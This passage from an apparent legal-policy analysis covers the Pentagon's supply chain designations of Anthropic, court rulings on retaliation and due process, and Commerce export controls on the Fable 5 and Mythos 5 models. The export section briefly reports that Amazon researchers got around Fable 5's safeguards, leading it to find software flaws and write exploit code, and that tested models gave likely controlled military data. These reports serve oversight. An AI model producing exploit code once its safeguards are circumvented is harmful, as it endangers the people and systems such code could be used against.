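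Lin also found the designation arbitrary and capricious, partly because Michael's memorandum came one business day after Hegseth announced the outcome. The only supporting document from before the announcement was a contractor's preliminary report dated February 26, which contained no evidence of the risks the Pentagon later claimed. In several years of working with Anthropic, the Pentagon had not documented any supply chain concerns about the company before March 2.

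Officials are allowed to start with a preferred outcome. The government cited a 2022 Supreme Court decision that let the Biden administration end a border policy it had openly wanted to end. Lin distinguished that case because the agency had spent six weeks reconsidering the question. She thought the Pentagon's haste and changing explanations suggested that officials had decided first and justified the decision later.

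The government's later conduct counted against it too. In April, Amodei and White House officials discussed working together on Anthropic's Mythos model. News reports said that the National Security Agency, which is part of the department that had declared Anthropic's products a danger to its systems, had begun using the model. Lin noted that the government offered no evidence to explain the apparent contradiction, though it could argue that using a model to find software flaws is safer than relying on it in combat.

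Lin required the secretary to explain why milder measures would fail, while the D.C. Circuit majority accepted that such measures would be slow and uncertain. Judges who follow Lin's approach will strike down more designations than judges who follow the majority's.

### Earlier designation cases

Foreign companies and organizations brought most of the earlier challenges to security designations. The main challenges are below, with Anthropic's two cases for comparison.

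| Case | What the government did | Outcome | Main reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| National Council of Resistance of Iran (D.C. Circuit, 2001) | Listed an Iranian opposition group as a foreign terrorist organization | The group won on due process but stayed on the list | No notice or chance to respond beforehand |
| Ralls (D.C. Circuit, 2014) | Ordered a Chinese-owned company to sell wind farm projects near a Navy site in Oregon | The company won on due process | It never saw the unclassified evidence |
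| Xiaomi (D.C. trial court, 2021) | Listed a phone maker as a Chinese military company, which triggered a ban on American investment | Preliminary injunction | Weak evidence and a misreading of the statute |
| Luokung (D.C. trial court, 2021) | Listed a mapping company under the same law | Preliminary injunction | Much the same as Xiaomi |
| Hesai (D.C. Circuit, August 2026) | Listed a maker of laser sensors as a Chinese military company | The company won on due process but stayed on the list | No prior chance to respond and no specific need for urgency |
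| Anthropic, Section 3252 (N.D. California, August 2026) | Designated an American lab a supply chain risk | Designation set aside | Outside the statute, arbitrary, retaliatory and without due process |
| Anthropic, Section 4713 (D.C. Circuit, September 2026) | Same | Designation upheld | Within the statute, with enough notice afterwards |

In the Iranian case, the D.C. Circuit found that the State Department had complied with the terrorism statute but violated the Constitution. The council had a presence in the United States, so it was entitled to see the unclassified evidence and respond to it. The court sent the matter back without lifting the designation, and the department kept the council on its list until 2012. In Ralls, the court did not review President Obama's judgment that the wind farms were a security risk, but the company did somewhat better than the council. It settled with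 the government in 2015 and was able to sell the projects.

Xiaomi won on the substance. The Pentagon had based its listing largely on the company's investments in 5G and AI and on an award its founder had received from the Chinese government. Judge Rudolph Contreras pointed out that more than 500 entrepreneurs had received the award, including leaders of an infant formula company. He was also skeptical of the claimed security interest because the Pentagon had not used the law for almost two decades. The Pentagon took Xiaomi off its list two months later. Contreras blocked Luokung's listing in May, and President Biden left both companies off the new investment blacklist he issued in June.

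The D.C. Circuit issued Hesai, the closest precedent in time, nine days before Lin relied heavily on it. The court required the government to disclose its unclassified evidence and hear from the company first unless it could show a "particularized need" for urgency. It also refused to presume that an earlier chance to respond would have made no difference.

### Procedure and judgment

Courts seem more willing to correct the executive's procedures than its judgments about security. In the Iranian case, Ralls and Hesai, the D.C. Circuit required a better hearing and left the assessment of danger to the executive. Judges know more about fair hearings than about terrorism or laser sensors. Requiring a hearing is also a cautious remedy because officials can hold one and reach the same decision again.

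This limits the value of a procedural victory. The Iranian group stayed on the terrorism list for eleven years after its first win. A company that wins mainly gets the government's reasons and a chance to answer them, which matters most if the government has made a factual mistake it is willing to correct.

Xiaomi and Luokung show that judges sometimes go further. In both cases, Contreras decided that the Pentagon's evidence did not fit the definition Congress had written, but he did not decide that the companies were harmless. Lin did much the same with Section 3252. A company therefore has a better chance if it argues that the evidence does not fit the statute than if it asks a judge to reassess the danger.

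Companies probably win less often than these few cases suggest, since the famous cases tend to be the ones the government lost. The government won in 2022, for example, when the D.C. Circuit upheld the Federal Communications Commission's decision to revoke China Telecom's license to operate in the United States. The court held that it was enough for the commission to give the company its reasons and a chance to respond in writing.

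The Section 4713 ruling, issued five weeks after Hesai, does not fit the pattern well because the majority let both the procedure and the judgment stand. The complaint in the rehearing petition that an American company received "less procedural protection than purported foreign terrorist organizations" is fair about when the hearing took place, although the Iranian group also stayed on the list while it waited for one.

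The majority had some grounds for treating Anthropic differently from the companies in Ralls and Xiaomi. Section 4713 has an express urgency exception. The Pentagon had also heard and rejected Anthropic's response by the time the court ruled, so the judges did not have to guess how the Pentagon would react. And the government was deciding what its own military would use, whereas in the earlier cases it was interfering with private investments. This last difference seems the most important, but it does not explain why Anthropic could not have been heard before the government acted.

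### Where the designations stand

As of early December 2026, the Section 3252 designation has no effect because Lin set it aside. She also ruled that Anthropic was entitled to a permanent injunction against the agencies that carried out Trump's ban, and she refused the government's request for a seven-day delay. Agencies can still end their contracts with Anthropic by ordinary lawful means.

The Section 4713 designation remains in force, so the Pentagon may not buy from Anthropic and its contractors may not use the company as a subcontractor on Pentagon work. The 180-day period for removing Claude from the Pentagon's systems ended around the beginning of September.

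The government appealed Lin's March preliminary injunction to the Ninth Circuit, and both sides agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. The appeal matters less now that Lin has issued a final judgment. Even if the Ninth Circuit upheld her entire ruling, it could not lift the Section 4713 designation, which only the D.C. Circuit or the Supreme Court can do.

On October 13, Anthropic petitioned the panel or the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and conflicts with the circuit's precedents on notice. It also warned that companies could face punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Former CIA director Leon Panetta, former national security officials and Catholic theologians have supported the request,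 according to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*. The court had apparently not answered by early December.

### Will the full court rehear the case?

Morse predicts that it will, based on the court's earlier reversals of rulings for the executive, and there is some support for this. In 2020, the full court overturned one panel that had blocked a congressional subpoena to a former White House lawyer, and another that had ordered a judge to drop the prosecution of Michael Flynn, Trump's former national security adviser. Henderson was in the majority on both panels, so her dissent against the executive this time is harder to dismiss as a reflex.

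However, a list of successes is little help in estimating the odds without a count of the petitions the court turned down. In July 2025 it declined to reconsider a ruling by Katsas and Rao that let the White House exclude the Associated Press from some events while an appeal continued. That dispute also involved alleged retaliation for speech, although it concerned a temporary order rather than a final decision.

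The conflict with Hesai is a better reason to expect a rehearing than the court's record. One panel cannot overrule another, and a main purpose of rehearing by the full court is to keep a circuit's decisions consistent. Anthropic sent the panel a new decision on August 19, the day after Hesai, so the judges had the chance to reconcile the two cases, but other members of the court may not be satisfied with how they did it. The case also matters to every Pentagon supplier, and no other appeals court can correct the D.C. Circuit's reading of Section 4713.

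Rehearing therefore seems more likely than in an ordinary case, but the evidence is too weak to call it probable. Granting it would normally vacate the panel's judgment but would not suspend the designation. Anthropic would remain excluded from Pentagon work during the rehearing unless the full court also granted the stay that the panel refused in April.

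## Retaliation, contract terms and the position of cautious labs

Anthropic also argued in both courts that the government was punishing it for speaking out. Judge Lin agreed, but the D.C. Circuit majority held that the Pentagon excluded Anthropic because it refused a contract term, not because of anything it had said. Which court is right affects whether other labs can keep a safety limit by staying quiet about it.

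### What counts as retaliation

The government retaliates unlawfully when it punishes a person or company for speech that the First Amendment protects. In California, Anthropic had to prove that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would "chill a person of ordinary firmness" (discourage them from speaking again), and that the speech was "a substantial motivating factor" in the response. Because the standard concerns an ordinary person, a company that keeps criticizing the government throughout its lawsuit can still win.

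The challenger has to show that speech was a substantial motive for the government's action, but not the only one. The government can still win by proving that it would have acted the same way without the speech. The Supreme Court set out this defense in 1977 in the case of Fred Doyle, an Ohio teacher whose school board declined to rehire him. The board cited his call to a radio station about a memo on teachers' dress and his obscene gestures at students. The Court held that the board could win if it proved that it would have let him go without the radio call, not just that it could have.

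A government that turns down a supplier because of the supplier's terms is not retaliating. If a snowplow company won't work on Sundays, a city that needs Sunday plowing can hire someone else, even if the owner has explained his reasons in the local newspaper. It would be retaliation if the city had been content with the schedule until the owner criticized the mayor. The case is difficult when the owner publishes one letter that both refuses Sunday work and criticizes the mayor for demanding it. Amodei's public statement of February 26 similarly combined a refusal with criticism of the demand.

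The legal blog post *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (Dorf on Law, 2026) called Anthropic's stance principled but argued that "the refusal itself is not speech". It allowed an exception where the government demands custom expression. Anthropic could have made this compelled speech argument against an order to retrain Claude. That argument seems weak here, because the contract clause concerned what the military could do with Claude, and the Pentagon dropped Anthropic instead of forcing it to change the model.

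### Vullo and Pickering

Officials can also punish speech through other companies. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the gun-rights group alleged that New York's financial regulator, Maria Vullo, had pressed insurers to stop dealing with it because of its advocacy. An appeals court had considered her conduct permissible government speech, but the Supreme Court unanimously disagreed and let the claim proceed, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *National Rifle Association v. Vullo*. Officials may criticize a group and urge others to avoid it, but they may not use their power over those others to suppress its speech. The Congressional Research Service's *Government Coercion of Private Speech* (2024) describes this as the line between attempts to "convince" and to "coerce".

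Vullo had argued that she was regulating business practices, not speech. The Pentagon made a similar argument in California, where it said that "no speech or expressive conduct is at issue" in a contract dispute. Lin cited *Vullo* in rejecting that argument. Hegseth's action was also more direct than anything the NRA alleged, since he openly ordered military contractors to stop doing business with Anthropic.

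*Vullo* doesn't help much with motive, though. The case was at an early stage, so the Supreme Court assumed that the NRA's allegations were true and did not have to decide why Vullo had acted. The appeals court dismissed the suit again in 2025 because officials are immune from damages when the law was not clearly settled at the time. That immunity doesn't block Anthropic's suit, which seeks court orders against the government rather than damages.

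The government has more control over the speech of people it pays. In 1968 the Supreme Court ruled for Marvin Pickering, an Illinois teacher who lost his job after criticizing the school board's spending in a letter to a newspaper. Since then, courts have weighed a public employee's interest in speaking on matters of public concern against the government's interest in running its services well.

The Court extended this "Pickering balance" to contractors in 1996. Keen Umbehr hauled trash for a Kansas county and often used meetings and local newspapers to accuse its commissioners of wrongdoing, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr*. The commissioners ended his contract. The Court held that the First Amendment protects contractors from retaliation, but that judges must also consider "the government's interests as contractor", as the summary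 on FindLaw puts it. This balance gives the Pentagon some discretion. For example, if a supplier disclosed confidential negotiating positions to reporters, it would be hard to work with, and officials could reasonably count that against it.

Lin decided that the Pickering balance did not apply to Anthropic, because the government had gone beyond its role as a customer by barring the company from every agency and telling private firms to stop dealing with it. The government's lawyer conceded at the hearing that the balance covers only decisions about contracts. Lin added that Anthropic would win even under this more flexible test, because a hypothetical risk to military software could not justify bans covering agencies with no national security work.

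At the same hearing, Lin asked whether the government could end a contract solely to stop a company from criticizing the president. The government's lawyer was "reticent to offer" a yes or no, although the law on that question is clear.

### Lin's ruling: punishment for going public

Lin readily found that the first two elements were met. Anthropic had spoken publicly about how the military should use AI, a subject of obvious public importance. The government did not dispute that its measures would discourage an ordinary company from speaking, and the parties argued instead over its motive.

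Lin's main evidence was what officials wrote. In a February 27 post, Hegseth accused Anthropic of "arrogance", "sanctimonious rhetoric" and "corporate virtue-signaling". Trump called it a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY". Both men accused it of trying to "strong-arm" the Pentagon. Lin took that word to mean public pressure rather than hard bargaining, because the private emails had been respectful and Amodei had offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

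Michael's memorandum was more damaging because it was the formal justification for the designation. He complained of Anthropic's hostility in the press and wrote that the company had "opted to publicly spat" with the department and was using the negotiations for its own public relations. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California treated these passages as direct evidence of motive.

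The government answered that it would have assessed the same risk if Anthropic had refused the term without any public statements. It also argued that a government trying to punish speech would not have kept negotiating after Anthropic went public. Lin drew the opposite conclusion from the continued talks. In her view, Michael and Amodei were working toward a contract by email while Hegseth and Trump prepared a public punishment. If officials were still willing to sign a deal on March 4, they probably did not want to punish Anthropic for its private bargaining position.

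One of her two other reasons for rejecting the defense was that the government had accepted Anthropic's limits for two years. This is a good point, though the Pentagon's needs had changed by late 2025.

The other reason is less convincing. The government had told the court it feared that Anthropic might secretly alter a model whatever its contract said. Lin took this as a concession that the company would have been designated even if it had accepted the Pentagon's terms on February 27. But Hegseth's ultimatum of February 24 suggests that accepting would have prevented the designation. The later argument by the government's lawyers about secret changes is weak evidence of what Hegseth would have done.

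The Ninth Circuit may view the motive evidence differently from Lin if it reviews the ruling. Earlier in 2026 it rejected a retaliation claim by federal employee unions against an executive order, even though talking points issued with the order contained hostile remarks. The court found that the government would have issued the order anyway. Lin distinguished that case because Trump and Hegseth had put the hostile language in the measures themselves, and because she saw no legitimate security reason for such broad bans.

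### The D.C. Circuit's ruling: exclusion for refusing a term

Judge Katsas agreed that the First Amendment "squarely protects" Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety and that excluding the company was a serious enough penalty to support a claim. But he could "discern no causal connection between the two", according to the passage of his opinion that Reason published.

He relied on the order of events. Anthropic had promoted safety limits since its founding, but the Pentagon still gave it a large agreement in July 2025 and tried to expand the relationship. In January 2026 Amodei published a long essay calling for limits on AI weapons in democracies, and the Pentagon kept negotiating. It acted only after Anthropic's final refusal. In their April order denying a stay, all three judges had already described the refusal as the "impetus" for the designation. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines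 to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reproduced that order.

Katsas gave little weight to the insults in Hegseth's post, writing that such rhetoric is seldom a good basis for judging whether an official action is lawful. He also noted that most of the post was about the contract. Hegseth had demanded access "for every LAWFUL purpose" and objected to a company holding a veto over military operations. Katsas concluded that the "nub of this dispute was contractual" and that the First Amendment does not require the Pentagon to keep a supplier it considers a risk.

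The trade association CCIA objected to this treatment of the post. Its president, Matt Schruers, complained that the court "dismisses the government's public denunciations" of Anthropic (Jones, 2026, *Tech Industry Concerned by DC Court Ruling in Pentagon Anthropic Dispute*).

### Where the two courts differ

The courts disagree about what the Pentagon would have done if Anthropic had refused the term and said nothing in public. Katsas thought the refusal alone explained the exclusion, while Lin thought the government had not proved that a quiet refusal would have led to the same measures.

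Judge Lin compared the private dispute with the public one. Anthropic had defended the same two limits in emails since December, and nobody mentioned a supply chain risk until the disagreement reached the newspapers. Judge Katsas compared the years of advocacy with the final refusal and found that officials had tolerated the advocacy. On February 26, Amodei refused the term and criticized the Pentagon's position in the same statement, so the timing of the punishment a day later doesn't show whether the refusal or the criticism prompted it.

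Hegseth's ultimatum supports Katsas's position. Hegseth issued it two days before Amodei's statement, and an official who mainly wanted to punish the company for what it had already said in the press would have had less reason to offer it a way to avoid punishment.

Michael's memorandum supports Lin. He wrote that the dispute had been "potentially manageable" before it became unacceptable, and he listed the company's press statements among the reasons for the change. In the passage Reason published, Katsas discussed Hegseth's post but not Michael's complaints about those statements. The complaints are harder to dismiss as angry rhetoric than the post is, because Michael made them in the document that justified both designations.

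The burden of proof probably mattered as well, because when the evidence is this mixed, the side that has to prove what would have happened is likely to lose. Lin found that speech was a substantial motive, so the government had to prove that it would have acted the same way without the speech. Katsas found no causal link, so the government never had to prove this.

The courts were also reviewing different measures. A refused contract term can explain why the Pentagon would stop buying Claude and keep it out of its contractors' military work, but not why the Federal Housing Finance Agency had to stop using Claude or why a contractor had to end unrelated business with Anthropic. Lin's conclusion is therefore strongest on the broad bans, which the D.C. Circuit did not review.

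The rulings on the two designations are harder to reconcile, because the government gave the same reasons for both designations. Lin seems right that speech was a substantial motive, because Michael wrote that it was. The ultimatum weakens her finding that the government had not shown it would have designated Anthropic even if the company had stayed silent.

### The argument that caution becomes costly

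Some of Anthropic's supporters draw a wider conclusion from the case. They worry that using national security powers in this way will make labs less careful, or at least less open about what worries them. The argument has four steps:

1. Other labs can see what the government did to Anthropic.
2. Anthropic's safety limits caused it.
3. The cost was large enough to affect a lab's decisions.
4. Labs will therefore drop similar limits, or stop talking about them.

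Trump and Hegseth announced their measures on social media, and Lin could see little reason for doing so before making the formal findings except to make a public example of Anthropic. Staff at rival labs were paying attention. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed one of the 15 outside briefs supporting Anthropic that are listed in the D.C. Circuit's opinion. One outside brief, by a fellow of the America First Policy Institute, supported the government.

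### Whether safety limits were the cause

Neither court doubts that the dispute began with Anthropic's limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, but the rulings have different implications for a lab that wants to keep such limits. On Lin's account, Anthropic might have escaped the worst measures by refusing privately, which would be bad for public debate but would preserve the limits. On the D.C. Circuit's account, even if Anthropic had kept quiet, it could have avoided exclusion only by giving up the limits. The D.C. Circuit's ruling, which cleared the government of retaliation, therefore gives more support to the claim that safety limits put a lab at a disadvantage.

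The Pentagon can fairly reply that it was objecting to a supplier's veto, not to caution, since a limit adopted for purely commercial reasons would cause the same difficulty. Companies with principles often lose business over them. If a chipmaker refused to sell parts for missiles, few people would call it persecution when the missile program bought its chips elsewhere. This reply justifies the loss of Pentagon contracts, but not the further penalties, such as the formal label and the ban on all commerce. For a lab deciding whether to keep a limit, though, losing contracts is a cost whatever the Pentagon's reason.

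OpenAI's deal with the Pentagon gives the reply some support. OpenAI announced the deal within hours of the government's break with Anthropic, and agreed that the Pentagon could use its models for all lawful purposes. It said the agreement still ruled out mass domestic surveillance and using the models to direct autonomous weapons, and that it would keep control of its own safety systems. The limits relied heavily on existing law and Pentagon policy. A few days later, after public criticism, the two sides strengthened the wording on surveillance.

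If that description is accurate, the Pentagon was willing to sign a contract that addressed both of Anthropic's concerns, as long as the supplier did not claim a right to set stricter limits than the law does. But in an internal memo of February 27, Amodei called the "safety layer" in OpenAI's deal "safety theater" and described much of the messaging about it as "straight up lies". He was writing about a competitor on a very bad day for his company, but his criticism had merit, because a limit that follows existing law adds little if the law itself is the problem, as Anthropic believed it was with surveillance.

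Politics may also have been a cause. Amodei wrote in the same memo that the Pentagon disfavored Anthropic not only because of its limits but also because it had not supported Trump and had supported AI regulation. Trump's post also suggests political hostility. If politics mattered, an equally cautious lab on better terms with the White House might have been treated less harshly. The evidence establishes that the limits started the dispute, but how much they contributed to the severity of the punishment can only be inferred from a single case.

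### How large the cost was

Most of the figures come from Anthropic's own declarations, which the government did not rebut. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company with what it called "deep fear, confusion, and doubt" about being associated with it. Investors raised similar concerns. One partner with a multimillion-dollar annual contract replaced Claude with a competitor's model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration, which has no role in weapons.

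Within about a week, the Treasury, the Department of Veterans Affairs and several other federal agencies had suspended or removed Claude. State Department staff received instructions "to cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP". The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, issued stop-work orders.

The largest figure, several billion dollars in lost 2026 revenue, is Anthropic's forecast of what would have happened without Lin's March injunction. The government cited news reports from April and June that Anthropic's revenue was growing. Lin replied that growth under the injunction could not show what would have happened without it. She was right about the broad bans, which the injunction had blocked, but the Section 4713 exclusion remained in force the whole time. The growth therefore suggests that a successful lab can survive losing the Pentagon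 as a customer, though a smaller lab that depended on defense work might not.

Other companies were also affected. In TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026), four technology trade groups reported terminated contracts and frozen partnerships. They said their members had spent weeks working out what the social media posts meant and whether they had to redesign products built with Claude's help. The brief gives no totals, and the groups represent companies with an interest in the outcome. Still, the disruption is plausible because the Section 4713 rules cover anything a contractor uses to perform an affected contract.

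The government also kept working with Anthropic, which makes the penalty look less severe. Anthropic briefed senior officials on its Mythos model before making it available outside the company, and later gave government partners access. News outlets reported in April that the White House budget office was preparing rules to let agencies use Mythos, and that NASA had begun deploying it, although NASA had cut off at least some access to Claude weeks earlier. A lab with a unique product evidently does not lose all its federal work by refusing a contract term. But the government would have less reason to make exceptions for a cautious lab whose models are no better than its rivals'.

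The cost was therefore real and could have been very large. Nobody has measured how it compares with the value of a safety limit, and the answer depends on the lab.

### Whether other labs have changed their behavior

The last step has the least evidence. In California, 38 employees of major AI companies warned that the government's measures would "chill open deliberation" among the people who best understand the technology and its potential for "catastrophic misuse". They are well placed to know how their colleagues think, but their warning was a prediction. By signing, they also showed that some employees of rival labs were still willing to criticize the government in public.

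Anthropic kept speaking out, as the D.C. Circuit noted when it refused a stay. But the company had already lost its Pentagon business and had strong reasons to keep arguing. A lab that has not yet angered the government has more to lose by speaking, and a decision to stay silent usually leaves no record.

OpenAI's acceptance of the Pentagon's terms is weak evidence that the punishment worked. The deal came so soon after the announcement that OpenAI's and Anthropic's talks with the Pentagon must have overlapped. Hegseth had required the "any lawful use" clause in January, and xAI had reportedly accepted it for classified work before the government acted against Anthropic. OpenAI and xAI could have agreed to win a large customer, without any fear of a designation. Better evidence would be a lab removing an existing limit after February and giving the risk of designation as its reason, or a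 comparison of several labs' policies for military customers before and after the dispute.

The trade groups instead predicted that technology companies would "rationally recalculate" whether selling to the government was worth the risk. A lab that left the federal market could keep all its safety limits, and its commercial customers would notice no change. The military would then be left with the suppliers that had the fewest objections. That might suit the Pentagon in the short run, but the Pentagon would lose the advice of companies willing to say what their models could not do reliably.

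Most of a lab's safety work doesn't involve a Pentagon contract. A lab can test a model for dangerous abilities, delay its release or publish what went wrong in training without asking the military to accept any limits. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April, while it was fighting both lawsuits, and there is no sign that the Pentagon penalized it for this. The argument about caution is therefore strongest for limits on what government customers may do, and much weaker for safety work in general.

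The D.C. Circuit majority's reasoning could apply to any lab that trains its models to refuse requests. The Pentagon has not designated another lab for similar training, so the risk is still theoretical for other labs. A lab that sells to the military could reduce it by offering a separate government model with fewer refusals. But Anthropic already offered such a model, Claude Gov, when Hegseth designated the company.

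## Treating access to a model as an export

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license before any foreigner could use its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Within hours, the company switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Anthropic had lost customers because of the Pentagon's designations, but this order took a product off the market. The department used export control law, which it had previously applied to AI mainly by restricting chips.

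### How export controls work

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 is the permanent legal basis for the Export Administration Regulations, according to Akin Gump's *The Export Control Reform Act and Possible New Controls* (2018). The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces these regulations. The regulations mostly cover "dual-use" items, meaning goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. For example, the same carbon fiber can make both bicycles and missile casings lighter.

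BIS publishes a control list of such items. Each entry has a code and a technical description, such as a minimum strength for carbon fiber. An exporter looks up the product and the destination to find out whether it needs a license. The same fiber might need a license for China but not for Canada. The State, Defense and Energy departments can also review license applications.

An export can take place entirely within the United States. In *Authority of the President*, a section of the U.S. Code, Congress told the president to prohibit unauthorized technology transfers to foreign persons inside the United States as well as abroad. If a chipmaker in Texas shows controlled manufacturing plans to an engineer who is an Indian citizen, the law treats this "deemed export" as an export to India. Green card holders do not count as foreign persons. Under BIS's *§ 734.13 Export*, a deemed export is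 the release of technology or source code, "but not object code". Source code is the version of a program that people write and read, while object code is the version that computers run. "Technology" means information needed to develop, produce or use a product.

BIS can also send a single company an is-informed letter, which names an item and the exports that now require a license. The letter takes effect immediately, and BIS does not normally publish it. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* describes how BIS regularly uses these letters to limit sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, often as a first step toward public restrictions.

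In August 2022, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) told Nvidia by letter that it needed a license to sell its best AI chips to China, and in October it issued a public rule that covered other chipmakers too. In April 2025, BIS sent Nvidia another letter requiring a license for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to stay within the public limits. Three months later, the administration told Nvidia it would allow those sales. *License to model* (2026), an analysis by the law firm HSF Kramer, warns that rules made this way can be reversed suddenly.

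### Weights, access and answers

A lab can send abroad a copy of a model's weights, access to the model, or the model's answers. Export law treats these differently.

Anyone with a copy of a model's weights can run the model without the lab's safeguards. Sending weights to a computer in another country looks much like an ordinary export of technology. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) considers weights the clearest fit for export control law.

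In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule, which covered chips and the weights of the most advanced closed models. The rule would have barred companies from storing those weights in countries under an American arms embargo, such as China. It would have let companies export them only to organizations based in closely allied countries, under strict security, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025).

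The rule was due to take effect on May 15, 2025, but the Trump administration announced that month that it would rescind the rule. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* treats the rule as rescinded, while Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes a policy of not enforcing it. Either way, BIS was not enforcing the listed control on model weights when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic.

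People who use a hosted model send questions to the lab's servers and get answers back, but they never receive the weights. In three opinions between 2009 and 2014, BIS advised that using cloud software remotely is not an export if the user does not receive the software's source code or underlying technology. Companies have relied on these opinions ever since. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS control remote access. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that lawmakers think BIS currently lacks this power.

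A model's answer can itself be an export. If a model explains to someone in Iran how to build a missile guidance component, the explanation may be as useful as a stolen blueprint. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that existing law covers such answers, and that the company running the model is probably the exporter. The Law Reform Institute tested models from four leading American developers. Each model gave information that would probably count as controlled military data in at least one category, though the testers did not try to get around its safeguards.

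A lab would find it hard to license answers one by one, because whether an answer needs a license depends on its technical content, whether the same information is already public, and the user's nationality and location, which the user can lie about. But the risk from some answers does not obviously justify controlling all of them, since most questions people ask a model have nothing to do with weapons.

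### From release to withdrawal

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share the same underlying model, but Fable 5 was meant for the public and has stronger safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of organizations that defend computer systems. The US government and the UK AI Security Institute helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the release.

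Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Government officials learned of their report and asked Anthropic to withdraw the model.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required Anthropic, "until further notice", to have a license to export either model anywhere in the world or provide it to any foreign person, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). This included Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that Lutnick had given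 no details of the security concern.

Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it cut off all of them. Continuing to serve them would have been very risky, because an exporter can be liable under the Act even if it did not know that a customer was foreign. The civil penalty for a violation can be more than $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Lutnick had not ordered Anthropic to stop serving Americans, and export law gave him no obvious power to do so.

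Two weeks later, on June 26, Lutnick let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organizations and their foreign employees, and to Anthropic's own foreign staff. The controls on Fable 5 stayed in place. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* reported that he reserved the right to change the list "at any time". On June 30 he withdrew the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 worldwide on July 1. Anthropic wrote on June 30 that it was still coordinating with the government on giving Mythos 5 to more partners, although it no longer needed a license to do so.

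### "Recklessness" or a misunderstanding

A senior official told Fox Business that Anthropic had brought the order on itself (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Sources told the outlet that officials had made clear that Fable 5 would be the first test of the June executive order on AI, and that Anthropic then dismissed their concerns. Rozenshtein summarizes a similar account from David Sacks, the former White House AI czar. Sacks said that the model had a weakness allowing the "operability of a cyber weapon", and that Anthropic refused when officials asked it to fix the weakness or withdraw the model.

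A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that officials gave no details in their first call and asked the company to pull Fable 5 within 90 minutes. The source denied that Anthropic had refused to fix anything. Officials also complained that they could not reach Amodei, supposedly because he was at a wellness retreat. The source denied that there was a retreat and said the company responded in 15 minutes.

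In both accounts, officials asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5, and the model stayed online until the letter arrived. Ninety minutes is very little time to decide whether to recall a product that, by Anthropic's count, had reached hundreds of millions of people. But officials who believed that foreign hackers could already use Fable 5 as a weapon would not have wanted to wait for a long technical discussion. Whether they were right to hurry depends on their evidence, which they have not published.

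Officials may have had another reason. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) relayed a report by the news site Semafor that the government suspected a China-linked group had already used the technique. Semafor could not establish the basis for the suspicion, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised it with the company.

At a House hearing, BIS's head, Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, defended the order as the result of the government's "evaluation of the risks", not of a phone call. He acknowledged that other departments had not formally reviewed it, but said that is-informed letters did not require such a review (S&P Global, 2026). Without that review, the letter is quicker than a license decision, but the State, Defense and Energy departments had no formal chance to point out mistakes.

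### What Lutnick relied on

Early accounts of the legal basis were guesses because the government had not published the letter. Just Security's first analysis, for example, discussed the department's power to send letters about weapons of mass destruction. Bloomberg published the letter on June 16. According to Mayer Brown, Lutnick relied on two other provisions, Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations and Section 4817(b)(1) of the 2018 Act.

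Under Section 744.22(b), BIS can require a license when there is an "unacceptable risk" that an item will end up in military intelligence work in certain countries, such as China and Russia. This plainly covers a sale to a Chinese military intelligence agency, but it is much harder to see how it covers a sale to an ordinary customer in Denmark. The government's best answer is that a Chinese intelligence officer can pose as a Danish customer online, so a narrower order would be easy to evade. That is a fair point, but it would also justify a worldwide license requirement for almost any online service useful to spies. Mayer Brown found no precedent for an order this broad under the provision.

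Section 4817(b)(1) lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security, including by informing a company that it needs a license, but only for technologies identified under another part of the section. The U.S. Code requires an interagency process for identifying them, with a public comment period. In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether he had followed this process. The government could reply that BIS asked for public comments on AI as a possible emerging technology in 2018, but a request for comments on a whole field does not amount to a finding about two particular models.

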